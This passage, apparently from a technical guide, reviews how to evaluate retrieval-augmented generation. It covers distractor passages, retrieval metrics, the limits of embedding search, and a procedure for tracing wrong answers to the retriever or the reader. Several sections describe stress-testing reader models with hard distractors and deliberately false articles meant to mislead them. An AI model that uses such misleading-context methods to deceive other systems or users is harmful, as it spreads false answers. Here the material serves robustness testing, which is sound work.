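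The irrelevant passages a retriever returns do more damage when they resemble an answer. In *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) gave six models one relevant passage and four irrelevant ones (distractors). Hard distractors lowered accuracy by five to nine points compared with weak ones, although recall and precision were identical. In another test, they selected five of 25 retrieved passages for each question, taking relevant passages first and filling the remaining places either by search rank or with the least distracting passages. For Llama-3.3-70B, the less distracting filler cut wrong answers from 9.5% to 3.0%, while correct answers rose only from 78.4% to 80.2%. Most of the drop in wrong answers came from the model declining to answer instead.

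A simple formula connects the retriever's success to the final accuracy. Let s be the share of questions with a gold passage in the prompt, a_g the reader's accuracy on those questions, and a_u its accuracy on the rest. Every question belongs to one group or the other, so the overall accuracy is the average of the two, weighted by their sizes:

accuracy = s·a_g + (1 − s)·a_u

In work on training readers to use passages selectively, a_g was 56.7% and a_u was 12.8%. With these figures, if s is 0.6, accuracy is 0.6 × 56.7 + 0.4 × 12.8 = 39.1%. Raising s to 0.7 increases accuracy to 43.5%. Each extra percentage point of s adds (a_g − a_u)/100, or 0.44 points of accuracy here. A perfect retriever would bring this system only to 56.7%, and any further gain would have to come from the reader.

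The s in this formula is a hit rate, not macro-recall. The two are equal when each question has exactly one relevant passage. When a question needs several passages, it should count as a hit only if all of them are in the prompt. If every relevant passage in the earlier example were needed, only question A would count, and s would be 0.33 rather than 1.0.

Measuring s on the finished prompt is also safer than measuring it on the retriever's output, because systems often trim passages to save space. *Recall Is Not Enough* (Bala, 2026) tested a small reader on HotpotQA's two-passage questions, with only 160 tokens of evidence in the prompt. The reader's word-overlap score against the correct answer was 0.596 when that answer appeared in the prompt and 0.123 when it did not. Trimming removed the answer for 27% of the questions whose gold passages were all in the top five. The true share is somewhat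 lower because the check missed paraphrased answers, and a larger token budget would reduce the loss further.

Passages can disappear before the search begins. Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, cut documents into pieces and discarded the very short pieces. With pieces of 80 tokens, 23 of 500 questions lost their answer this way, compared with three at 140 tokens. Recall measured only on the surviving passages would not include these losses.

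The formula becomes misleading when a builder raises s by increasing k. It treats a_g and a_u as constants, but a larger k adds distractors as well as gold passages, and the distractors can lower both. In *Toward Optimal Search and Retrieval for RAG* (2024), Leto, Bhati and colleagues increased k from 10 to 100 for a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model. Recall rose from 39% to 69%, but the reader's score for correct answers fell from 38.7% to 32.8%.

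Muthyam observed the same pattern at much smaller k. Going from three passages to five raised the share of prompts containing the answer from 74.9% to 79.6%, but exact-match accuracy fell from 48.1% to 36.7%. If the reader was almost never right when its prompt lacked the answer, a_g fell from about 64% to 46%. The reader was a small, older model that accepted only 512 tokens, so some of the longer prompts may have been cut off.

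Raising s with a better retriever at the same k is less risky, because each additional gold passage displaces a distractor. But a_g may still change. Trappolini and colleagues cite earlier evidence that irrelevant passages from strong retrievers mislead readers more than those from weak retrievers.

### When recall matters more than precision

Whether a builder should accept more distractors to get more gold passages depends on the reader model. Li and Ouyang (2024), in *A Systematic Investigation of Knowledge Retrieval and Selection for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, studied this by simulating retrievers of varying quality. For questions with labelled evidence, they included each gold sentence with one probability and each distractor sentence with another, and varied the two probabilities to change recall and precision separately.

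The table shows word-overlap scores for answers to 500 HotpotQA questions. "Everything" means all the gold sentences and distractors, which gives a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.06.

| Reader | No passages | Everything | Gold only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.437 | 0.780 | 0.828 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.298 | 0.545 | 0.671 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.260 | 0.151 | 0.627 |

Including about sixteen distractor sentences for every gold one lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini, the strongest of the three models, by less than five points. Recall predicted its accuracy well, and precision made only a small difference at a given level of recall. Mistral-7B was less accurate when given all the sentences than when given none. Its accuracy more closely followed *knowledge F1*, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R) and is high only when both are high.

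This matters for filters, which can only remove passages. When GPT-4o-mini itself selected the useful sentences, precision rose from 0.06 to 0.35, but recall fell to 0.69. The lost evidence outweighed the benefit of having less irrelevant text in the prompt, and the answer score dropped from 0.780 to 0.724.

The results were less clear on a second dataset, which contains conversations about Wikipedia topics. Annotators had marked only one sentence as gold for each reply, and many of the supposed distractors were probably useful too. Adding more text often helped, regardless of its measured precision.

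Reader models have improved since 2024, which favours recall. But the distractors in HotpotQA are true sentences about other things, and *DRNOISE* showed with a much newer model that a reader can tolerate those without tolerating false ones.

Leto and colleagues found that recall also has diminishing returns. On questions with five gold passages each, including one in the prompt rather than none greatly improved correctness, but the gains began to level off once about half of the gold passages were present.

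The case for recall is stronger when users cannot notice an omission. Roberts and colleagues make this argument about clinical tools that search a patient's record and summarise it for a doctor. The doctor can catch an invented diagnosis by following its link to the source note. An omitted diagnosis has no link, so the doctor would have to read the whole record to find it, which the tool was supposed to make unnecessary. A retriever may also miss the latest laboratory result and return an older one, so that the summary is faithful to its source but out of date.

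In the lead author's ongoing interview study, all eight clinicians interviewed so far raised hallucination as a concern. None had thought seriously about omissions until the interviewer mentioned them, but all then agreed they were a significant problem. Roberts and colleagues predict that retrieval errors will increasingly limit these tools, because language models are improving faster than core search methods. They know of no large-scale study of the harm, so their argument is about which errors are hard to catch, not how often they occur.

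### Metrics that penalise distractors

Recall does not account for distractors, and precision penalises them all equally. Among older ranking measures, mean reciprocal rank averages 1 divided by the position of the first relevant passage, and nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain) gives less credit to relevant passages further down the list. Both suit a person who reads search results from the top and stops when satisfied, but a reader model receives all k passages at once.

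Trappolini and colleagues designed a measure for this situation, called UDCG (utility and distraction-aware cumulative gain). They give the reader one passage at a time, tell it to decline if the passage is insufficient, and record the probability that it declines. The utility of passage p for question q is

u(q, p) = R × (1 − probability of declining)

where R is 1 for a relevant passage and −1 for any other. For an irrelevant passage, the size of u is the distracting-effect score from the *Smokey and the Bandit* example. The score for a whole prompt is

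UDCG = σ( (sum of positive utilities)/k + γ × (sum of negative utilities)/k )

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) keeps the result between 0 and 1, and γ sets the weight of the penalty. A γ of one third worked well across models.

Suppose five passages include one gold passage with a utility of 0.9. If the other four are weak distractors at −0.1 each, the sum inside σ is 0.18 − 0.027 = 0.153, and UDCG is 0.54. If they are hard distractors at −0.9 each, the sum is 0.18 − 0.24 = −0.06, and UDCG falls to 0.49. Precision is 0.2 in both cases.

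To test UDCG, the researchers gave each model ten sets of passages per question and checked how well each metric ranked the sets by the quality of the resulting answer. Averaged over six models and five datasets, the rank correlation was about 0.64 for UDCG, 0.58 for precision and 0.54 for nDCG. Precision did better than nDCG, which suggests that giving less weight to lower-ranked passages doesn't help here.

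The penalty for distractors accounts for only part of UDCG's advantage. On the Natural Questions dataset, precision averaged 0.55. Replacing yes-or-no relevance labels with graded utilities raised this to 0.58, and adding the penalty raised it to 0.61. Much of the benefit therefore comes from recognising that some relevant passages are hard for the reader to use.

*Practical RAG Evaluation* (2025) argues against building such a penalty into a retrieval metric, on the grounds that distractors often do less harm to recent models and the penalty would become outdated. It proposes instead to measure the share of a question's most useful evidence that reaches the top k, much like macro-recall with graded relevance. UDCG also requires the reader's output probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide, and changing the reader means scoring the passages again.

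Macro-recall is better than UDCG for tracking a retriever over time because it does not depend on the reader. A builder who has chosen a reader and is comparing two retrievers with similar recall would learn more from UDCG.

### The small cost of approximate search

Comparing a question with every vector in a large collection is slow, so most large systems use approximate nearest-neighbour search, which skips most of the comparisons and misses some of the closest vectors. Engineers report its accuracy as *search recall*, the share of the k truly closest passages that the search returns. This differs from the recall defined above because the closest passages are not necessarily relevant.

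Leto and colleagues found that lowering search recall from 1.0 to 0.7, with k = 10, made answers only slightly worse. The share of gold passages found fell only from 38.7% to 36.1% on one dataset and from 27.8% to 24.5% on another. Removing gold passages directly did much more harm.

Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis found that answer quality barely changed on five benchmarks as search recall fell from 1.0 to 0.4. They attribute this to many passages lying at almost the same distance from the question when vectors have hundreds of dimensions, so the passages that the approximate search returns are about as close as the ones it missed. They propose measuring this closeness directly by dividing each returned passage's distance by that of the true neighbour at the same rank, averaging the ratios over the k ranks and inverting the average. If the returned passages are 5% further away on average, the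 score is 0.95.

Two of their three measures of answer quality compare the overall similarity of texts, so they could easily miss a single wrong date. Anyone building a system for questions that depend on exact details should repeat the test before accepting a search recall of 0.4. For most systems, though, the embedding model is worth examining before the search settings.

### What limits embedding search

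Researchers disagree about whether embedding models fail for lack of space. Most of these models represent a text as a single vector of d numbers, and there is a mathematical limit on what such vectors can do. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, considered a collection of n documents in which any k of them might be the right answer to some question. For every such set, there must be a question vector that scores all k documents above all the others, by a gap of at least 2γ. They proved that this requires

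d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of possible sets. The proof shows that the question vectors for any two different sets must be at least 2γ apart. Only a limited number of points with that spacing fit on a sphere in d dimensions, so the number of sets cannot exceed (1 + 1/γ)^d.

With a million documents and γ = 0.1, embeddings need at least 12 dimensions for sets of two documents, 425 for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 dimensions. The bound therefore doesn't prevent a retriever from finding one or two passages, but it could matter for questions with hundreds of relevant documents.

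The researchers also built LIMIT, a dataset of 50,000 short profiles of invented people and the things they like. Each of its 1,000 questions asks who likes a certain thing, and exactly two profiles are correct. Leading embedding models struggled to find even 20% of the correct profiles in their top 100 results, while BM25 found nearly all of them. Given all the profiles from a 46-profile version at once, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every question correctly.

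A shortage of dimensions cannot be the main reason for these failures. When Weller and colleagues optimised the vectors directly instead of producing them with a language model, 12 dimensions were enough for the 46-profile version, yet models with up to 4,096 dimensions could not solve it. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) then proved in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* that vectors can separate relevant from irrelevant documents almost as widely as they could with unlimited dimensions, even if the number of dimensions grows only with the logarithm of the collection's size.

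Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, traced the failures to the question's vector. They kept the document vectors fixed and used the list of correct documents to compute the best question vector they could find for each question. These vectors achieved recall above 95% on nearly all of 20 datasets. The vectors that embedding models produced from the questions rarely exceeded 50% and often fell below 25%. The 95% figure is a generous ceiling, since no real retriever has the list of correct documents, but it shows that the document vectors left room for much better results.

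Training on similar questions did not close the gap. On BRIGHT, a benchmark whose questions often share few words with the relevant documents, a tuned four-billion-parameter model reached a recall of 0.98 on its training questions but only 0.25 on new ones. The Belgian retriever gained far more from tuning, perhaps because its questions often concerned the same few statutes. Wikum and colleagues also constructed an artificial task in which a small network could produce perfect question vectors, but a broad class of training methods would need exponentially many steps to do better than chance. It is unknown whether real questions are ever hard in this way.

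Some tasks seem to need more than one vector per text. *Multi-vector* models keep a vector for each token and compare the question's tokens with the passage's. On LIMIT, a tuned multi-vector model found 99.8% of the correct profiles for new questions, while the tuned single-vector model found 6.8%. Garg and Shiragur (2026) proved in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* that for certain families of questions and documents, single vectors must be exponentially large to rank everything correctly, while multi-vector representations can stay much smaller.

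Builders whose retriever has low recall should therefore try a keyword method and a multi-vector model on real questions before switching to longer embeddings. Keyword search, however, can miss synonyms. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the 46-profile version with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by 89%, compared with 39% for one of the leading embedding models.

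## Testing how far the model is misled by bad passages

Even a good retriever returns some distractors, so a builder needs to know how much they harm the reader's answers. The builder can measure this by asking the reader the same questions several times and changing only the passages in the prompt.

### The four-condition test

This table uses invented accuracies to show how to read the results.

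| Condition | Passages in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No-retrieval baseline | None | 50% |
| Gold only | The gold passages | 90% |
| Gold plus distractors | The gold passages and some distractors | 82% |
| Distractors only | Distractors and no gold passage | 35% |

Three differences matter:

- Correct evidence is worth 40 points to this reader (from 50% to 90%). A small gain here, from a low baseline, would point to under-reliance or to trouble understanding the passages.
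- Distractors cost 8 points even when the evidence is in the prompt (from 90% to 82%).
- When the retriever misses the evidence, the passages it returns instead cost 15 points compared with not searching at all (from 50% to 35%).

Gold-only accuracy, here 90%, is also the most that a better retriever could achieve with this reader.

A drop in average accuracy can understate how many answers changed. The drop from 50% to 35% could mean that the reader lost 15 correct answers per hundred questions, or that it lost 25 and gained 10. Comparing the answers question by question shows which happened. It also gives the share of correct unaided answers that become wrong when the reader is given bad passages, which *HealthContradict* calls vulnerability to misleading context.

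An older experiment shows why abstentions need a separate count. In *How Easily do Irrelevant Inputs Skew the Responses of Large Language Models?*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) first recorded each model's unaided answer to questions such as "In what city was Julius Erving born?" They then showed it one irrelevant passage. For this question, a related passage described a memorable game that the basketball player had played in Baltimore. The model could choose its earlier answer, the wrong answer that the passage suggested, or "I'm not sure".

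GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the wrong answer 22.5% of the time after a related passage and 5.5% after an unrelated one. But it chose "I'm not sure" 28.3% of the time after related passages and 72.3% after unrelated ones, so it abandoned its earlier answer more often when the passage was unrelated (78% against 51%). Which kind of passage was worse depends on how much an unnecessary abstention harms the user.

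Several details of the set-up can distort the comparisons. If the prompt tells the model to answer only from the passages, declining to answer is the right response when all the passages are distractors, so a builder should test with the wording that the finished system will use. The order of the passages can affect the answer, so each question is worth running with the gold passage in more than one position. Distractors also make the prompt longer, and another run with unrelated passages of the same length shows how much of the loss comes from the added length.

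The distractors must also be no help in answering the question. Amiraz and colleagues discarded any passage that contained the correct answer word for word, or that a separate model judged to imply it. Finally, detecting small effects takes many questions. At 50% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about 3.7 points with 700 questions and 6 points with 270, although comparing conditions on the same questions usually narrows it.

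### Scoring a single passage

Running the whole test for every candidate distractor would be slow. Amiraz and colleagues devised a cheaper way to find the ones most likely to mislead, the distracting-effect score behind the *Smokey and the Bandit* example. As in the test behind UDCG, the model sees one passage at a time and must answer from it or reply "NO-RESPONSE". The score of an irrelevant passage p for question q is

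DE_q(p) = 1 − P("NO-RESPONSE" | q, p)

If the model gives "NO-RESPONSE" a probability of 0.1, the passage scores 0.9. The model does not need to write an answer, because the probability comes from processing the prompt once.

A passage can score high without misleading the model, because a model that ignores the instruction and answers from memory also fails to abstain. The researchers therefore use the score mainly to rank passages for the same question, since answering from memory should raise all of those scores similarly.

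To check that the score predicts real harm, the researchers added one scored passage to a prompt that already held the gold passage. Hard distractors scored above 0.8 and weak ones below 0.2. The results, published in May 2025, cover questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, and are averaged over both orders of the two passages.

| Reader | Accuracy with gold only | Points lost to a weak distractor | Points lost to a hard distractor |
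|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6% | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6% | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1% | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5% | 4.4 | 11.4 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1% | 2.6 | 10.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9% | 5.4 | 11.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4% | 2.0 | 8.7 |

One hard distractor lowered scores by 6 to 11 points, even though the prompt always contained the answer. A weak one lowered them by between half a point and five points. Within each model family, the smallest model lost the most, but Llama-3.3-70B still lost nearly six points.

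The seven models also tended to rank passages in much the same order. Amiraz and colleagues therefore argue that distraction is a property of the passage and depends little on the model. This holds for the ranking but not for the size of the effect, as the *Smokey and the Bandit* passage showed. A developer can use a small open model to find hard distractors, but would still need to test the model that will answer the questions to learn how many correct answers become wrong.

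The best place to find misleading passages for the test is near the top of the retriever's own results. Irrelevant passages were more distracting the higher they ranked, and adding a reranker made those in the top five even more distracting. A passage that looks enough like an answer to rank highly is also likely to mislead the model.

### Ordinary search results

Readers look much more robust when they receive whatever a search returns, useful passages included. Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested 11 models on 1,500 questions, with passages from Wikipedia. They used two retrievers, between 5 and 100 passages, and three orders: best first, best last and shuffled. For each model they calculated three measures:

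- The *no-degradation rate* is the share of trials in which the model did at least as well with passages as without.
- *Retrieval size robustness* is the share in which it did at least as well with k passages as with any smaller number tested.
- *Retrieval order robustness* is 1 − 2σ, averaged over trials, where σ is the standard deviation of the score across the three orders.

Every model scored above 80% on all three, and GPT-4o and o3-mini passed 90%. Most models generally became more accurate as the researchers added passages, unlike the seven-billion-parameter Mistral model in Leto and colleagues' experiment. GPT-4o and o3-mini did best with the top-ranked passage first, while the other nine did best with it last, next to the question. Cao and colleagues conclude that builders need not worry much about the number or order of passages.

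The no-degradation rate is easy to misread, however. Any question the model got wrong without passages counts as a success, because its answer cannot get worse. A model that answers only 15% of questions correctly without passages can therefore never score below 85%, even if retrieval makes all of its correct answers wrong.

A seemingly good score can hide how much passages mislead a model. Retrieval made Mistral-Large's answers worse on about 14% of the questions, and its overall accuracy was lower with retrieval than without. If it had answered half of the questions correctly without retrieval, that 14% would be more than a quarter of its correct answers. Avoiding these losses would have raised its accuracy with retrieval by about 12 points.

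The researchers also tried two changes to the prompt. In the first, they asked the model to draft an answer without passages, then gave it the draft along with the passages. This made every model more robust but seemed to limit how much it could gain from retrieval. In the second, they asked the model to pick out the relevant passages first, which did not improve robustness.

### Answers the model already knew

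*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, March 2026) measured the losses directly by separating questions that a model could answer unaided from those it could not. The main test covered four models with 360 million to 7 billion parameters.

Ordinary search results overturned about half of what the largest model, Qwen2.5-7B, had known. It kept 48.8% of its correct answers, and it answered 8.0% of the questions that had previously defeated it. Since it knew only 18.5% of the answers to begin with, the net change in accuracy was

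0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 = −3.0 points

Retrieval made the model slightly worse overall. When Pandey ensured that the top passage contained the answer, the model had a net gain of 4.2 points, but it still got wrong 41.6% of the questions it could answer without retrieval.

Telling a model that it could ignore the passages made little difference in two tests, both on models that are weak by present standards. In the first, Qwen2.5-3B scored 19.5% on 200 questions with no passages and 12.0% when told to answer from the context. When told to use the context only if it helped, and otherwise to rely on its own knowledge, it scored 12.5%, or one more question correct. In the second, Wu and colleagues found little effect from telling GPT-3.5 Turbo to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information". However, in Zhou and colleagues' larger test, allowing prior knowledge did reduce the damage.

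Pandey's figures probably exaggerate the problem. Qwen2.5-3B answered 80.9% of questions correctly with a gold passage in the study by Amiraz and colleagues, but only about 18% in Pandey's study when the top passage was sure to contain the answer. Pandey used somewhat different questions and a compressed 4-bit version of the model, but two other differences seem more important.

Pandey required an exact match, which is much stricter than the scoring used by Amiraz and colleagues, who accepted any reply that included the correct answer. A reply that the capital of Australia is Canberra, "which was selected as the capital in 1908", counted as wrong. Strict scoring also distorts the comparison with the baseline. A question counted as known only if the model had given the bare answer, so any passage that made the model wordier would appear to have destroyed its knowledge. Accepting wordy and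 partial answers would raise Qwen2.5-7B's score on previously unknown questions from 14.6% to about 21%.

The supposedly ideal passages were also doubtful, because many of them probably mention the right name or date without answering the question. The collection held about 2% of English Wikipedia, yet for 76% of the questions it had a passage containing the answer's wording. Refusals made up 24% of Qwen2.5-7B's failures with these passages, and some of those refusals may have been reasonable.

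The loss with ordinary search results is easier to believe, since the retriever's top five results included the answer for only 28% of Natural Questions items and 21% of HotpotQA items. Most prompts were therefore close to the distractors-only condition. Llama-3.1-8B, which Pandey ran at full precision on 200 questions, also scored lower with passages (17.5%) than without them (24.0%).

### Unrelated, similar and false passages

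Stronger models also lose accuracy, but how much they lose depends heavily on the passages. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, January 2026) introduced NoisyBench, which adds irrelevant material to 11 existing datasets. The researchers tested seven reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, on its 2,766 questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 77.8 on the original questions, 70.8 with random documents, 62.5 with an unrelated chat history and 48.0 with hard distractors.

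These are harmonic means, which give extra weight to the lowest scores. The ordinary average for Gemini 2.5 Pro falls less, from 80.2 to 57.0. The choice of average matters even more for the study's most striking result, an 80.6% drop for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, whose ordinary average fell by 45%. Much of the 80.6% drop comes from one customer-service task, on which the model's score fell from 10.2 to 0.8.

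Another scoring choice has the opposite effect. On most of the datasets, Lee and colleagues let a model try each question several times, often eight, and estimated the chance that at least one attempt succeeded. A distractor that misled the model in seven of eight attempts would not lower this score, so accuracy on a single attempt may fall further than this score does.

Only three of the 11 datasets involve retrieval. Their hard distractors came from the original benchmarks, while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the hard distractors for the other eight. Each cell shows the score without distractors, then the score with hard ones.

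| Reader | SealQA | MultihopRAG | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.6 → 64.0 | 84.0 → 33.0 | 87.3 → 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 60.4 → 41.4 | 70.0 → 63.3 | 80.0 → 67.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.4 → 37.6 | 77.0 → 72.4 | 85.0 → 64.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 52.8 → 31.7 | 75.8 → 29.0 | 70.0 → 16.2 |

The distractors barely affected Gemini 2.5 Pro on SealQA, although they lowered the other three models' scores by 19 to 23 points. They more than halved Gemini's scores on the other two datasets. On MultihopRAG, Gemini lost 51 points, while gpt-oss-120b lost fewer than five. A model's robustness on one set of passages is therefore a poor guide to its robustness on another.

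Similar passages might do more harm than random ones because they resemble the evidence, or because they are longer. Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues separated these two explanations in *MUDDLE* (August 2026). They asked 270 questions about long documents and added two or four other documents of 10 to 40 pages each. The hard distractors were on the same topic as the source. The random ones were hard distractors from other questions, so they were about as long.

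With only the source, gpt-5-mini scored 76.3%. Adding four random documents lowered this to 74.8%, while adding four hard distractors lowered it to 70.7%, so resemblance hurt this model more than length did. The results for grok-4.3 were less consistent. Its score fell from 74.4% to 70.7% with four random documents and 68.2% with four hard distractors, but there was no such gap between random documents and hard distractors when only two were added. Gemini-3.5-flash stayed within about two points of its source-only score throughout. The researchers ran each condition only once, so they treat differences this small as suggestive.

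False passages are far more damaging. *RAGSTRESS* (Yang, Ma and Du, October 2026), which is separate from the similarly named RAG-Stress, turned exam questions into short reference articles. Claude 3 Haiku then rewrote each article in several ways. One version replaced the content with filler, one presented a wrong option as the answer, and one asserted a wrong answer to contradict the reader model's stored knowledge. Each reader model answered 700 multiple-choice questions with the five top-ranked articles of a given type. The last three columns average over three levels of severity.

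| Reader | No articles | Accurate | Filler | Contradiction | Wrong option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 89.2% | 74.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7% | 99.4% | 98.2% | 51.0% | 52.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1% | 99.9% | 98.9% | 65.0% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1% | 100.0% | 99.0% | 42.1% | 29.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.3% | 98.6% | 94.0% | 31.7% | 27.2% |

Llama-3.1-8B scored 42.3% with no articles and 94.0% with filler, so most of the filler articles must still have revealed the answer. Yang and colleagues take the filler results as a sign that off-topic content is easy to discard, but this condition resembles gold plus distractors and provides little evidence about what a model does when it has no useful passage.

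The readers scored far higher when some accurate articles were available. In a search of the whole collection, where about 79% of the retrieved text came from altered articles, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 95.0% and Llama-3.1-8B scored 74.7%. A test on such a mixture can make a reader look safe even though it would fail badly when every retrieved passage is wrong.

### Agents and longer reasoning

An agent that searches repeatedly has more chances to correct a mistake, but also to pick up distractors. Lee and colleagues gave reasoning models tools such as a retriever and a calculator. The resulting agents outperformed the same models without tools on clean questions, but did worse than the models alone when the questions came with random documents, unrelated chats or hard distractors.

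The researchers suggest that an agent treats tool output as reliable, carries an early mistake into later steps, and makes further unhelpful searches because of what it has already read. The experiment did not test these explanations separately. The agents in *DRNOISE*, however, searched less after encountering a false document. A likely reason is that a false document, unlike an irrelevant one, appears to answer the question.

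Another test shows that noise can affect some of these systems more than others. Search-R1 is an open system trained by trial and error to write its own search queries while it reasons. In *TRIO* (November 2026), Ren, Luo and colleagues replaced some of its top five passages with passages ranked about 1,000th in the search. They did the same to their own system, TRIO-8B, which uses three separately trained models, one each for searching, judging the evidence and answering. The table gives exact-match accuracy on two sets of questions that need several facts each.

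| System and dataset | No replacement | One replaced | Three replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, MuSiQue | 18.4% | 15.3% | 1.4% |
| Search-R1, Bamboogle | 46.4% | 19.2% | 16.0% |
| TRIO-8B, MuSiQue | 18.6% | 17.1% | 13.5% |
| TRIO-8B, Bamboogle | 49.6% | 45.6% | 40.0% |

Replacing passages removes evidence as well as adding noise, so we cannot tell from this test how much of the drop is due to distraction. Lost evidence alone seems unlikely to explain Search-R1's large drop, since TRIO-8B's was far smaller under the same treatment. But the two systems write different queries, and one system's developers ran the comparison. It is also unclear why a single replacement did so much damage on Bamboogle but little on MuSiQue.

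More reasoning does not necessarily help a model recover. Lee and colleagues grouped questions by how closely the distractor resembled the question. As the resemblance increased, accuracy fell and the models wrote longer chains of reasoning. Longer distractors did not have this effect, which suggests that the models used the extra reasoning to work out whether similar text was relevant.

The paper describes this as a case where more computation leads to worse results. However, the researchers did not vary how long a model reasoned about the same prompt, and a confusing passage could cause both the extra reasoning and the error. Wu and colleagues did change the reasoning directly. When they asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to think step by step, it became more likely to choose the misleading answer. That model had no special training in reasoning, so the result may not apply to the models in NoisyBench.

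### Why the results disagree

Artificial wording is probably not the main reason earlier studies found weak robustness, although Cao and colleagues attribute that finding to artificial passages unlike real search results. Amiraz and colleagues compared real search results with passages that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to be misleading. For about half of the questions, the top irrelevant result of a reranked search was at least as distracting as anything the other methods found or produced.

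A more important difference is whether the prompt also contains the answer. Real search results often include useful passages, which offset much of the harm. In Amiraz and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, the gains came mostly on questions whose prompts had no relevant passage, where models without the fine-tuning were most vulnerable. Judging by the RAGSTRESS results for wrong answers, it matters at least as much whether the bad passages are false or just irrelevant.

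The format of the questions also affects the results. Wu and colleagues gave each model three misleading passages and one that supported its own answer. Llama-2-7B gave the misleading answer 42.4% of the time on multiple-choice questions and 14.1% of the time when it answered in its own words. For GPT-3.5 Turbo the rates were 5.5% and 2.7%. Since RAGSTRESS uses only multiple-choice questions, it may overstate how often the same articles would mislead a model in ordinary use.

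The effect of model size depends on how a study counts losses. In Pandey's test with ordinary search results, Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 64% of the answers it knew and Qwen2.5-7B lost 51%, so the larger model was more robust by this measure. But the larger model knew about twice as many answers, so it lost answers on a larger share of all questions, 9.5% compared with 5.8% for the smaller one. Cao and colleagues found a lower no-degradation rate for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 than for the 8-billion version for the same reason.

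A model that knows more can still be worse at resisting false passages. Without articles, Qwen3-32B answered 83.1% of the RAGSTRESS questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.6 answered 78.6%. When given articles that supported a wrong option, Qwen3-32B fell to 29.9% and Claude Opus 4.6 to 74.7%. A builder who chose between them by accuracy without articles would pick Qwen3-32B, which false articles mislead far more often.

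## Tracing a wrong answer to the retriever or the reader

The four-condition test measures how well a reader handles distractors on average, but it does not explain why the system got a particular question wrong. The repair depends on that cause. A better reader cannot use a passage the retriever failed to return, and a better retriever does little if the reader already had the right passage but based its answer on another.

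*Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding the cause of each wrong answer. The method is part of TREK (Temporal Reasoning over Evolving Knowledge), a set of tools and benchmarks. It requires a reference answer, the web pages that support it (the gold passages), and a record of the system's queries and search results, but not access to the model's internals.

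### The diagnostic procedure

A person first checks that the reference answer is still correct and that the grader was right to reject the system's answer. These checks are important for facts that change. Of the annotation errors that Hu and colleagues found, 76% involved answers that had since changed, and another 10% involved gold pages that no longer supported the answer.

The procedure then has three steps:

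1. Check whether the search returned the evidence. If the gold pages are not among the results, a language model reduces them to a sentence or two of key evidence and looks for the same facts in the pages that the search did return. If the facts are missing there too, a model judges the queries. The label is *retrieval* if the queries were reasonable, and *pre-retrieval* if they had the wrong name, date or target.
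2. Rerun the reader with only the gold pages. If it still answers wrongly, the label is *interpretation* and the procedure stops.
3. If it answers correctly, rerun it with the gold pages and everything the search originally returned. A wrong answer now earns the label *distraction*.

A failure that passes every step is labeled *randomness*, because it did not happen again. The reruns happen even when the first step finds evidence missing, so one wrong answer can have two labels.

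Suppose a user asks who coaches the Riverton Hawks, an invented football club. The right answer is Lopez, who took over in October, but the system answers Field. The gold page is the club's announcement of the appointment. The retriever missed that page but returned a newspaper report of the same appointment, so it did supply the evidence needed to answer. Given only the announcement, the reader answers Lopez, which rules out an interpretation error. Given the announcement and the original search results, it answers Field again, so the error is labeled distraction. One of those results is a November article about the club's youth team, which Field coaches.

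Suppose the query had been "Riverton Hawks coach 2024", and the search had therefore returned neither the announcement nor the newspaper report. The first label would be pre-retrieval. The last rerun would still include the announcement, and if the reader answered Field again, the failure would also count as distraction, because correcting the query would not have been enough. In such a case, the second label is a prediction about what the reader would have done with the evidence.

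A pre-retrieval failure should be attributed to whatever wrote the query. In an agent, the model that writes the answer usually writes the query too, so the retriever and reader are harder to separate than in a system that searches once with the user's own words.

Doing each rerun only once can also mislabel an error. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, whatever else is in the prompt. It would fail the gold-only rerun 40% of the time, and the error would be labeled interpretation. It would pass that rerun but fail the next one 24% of the time (0.6 × 0.4), and the error would be labeled distraction even though the distractors had no effect. Repeating each rerun several times reduces this problem.

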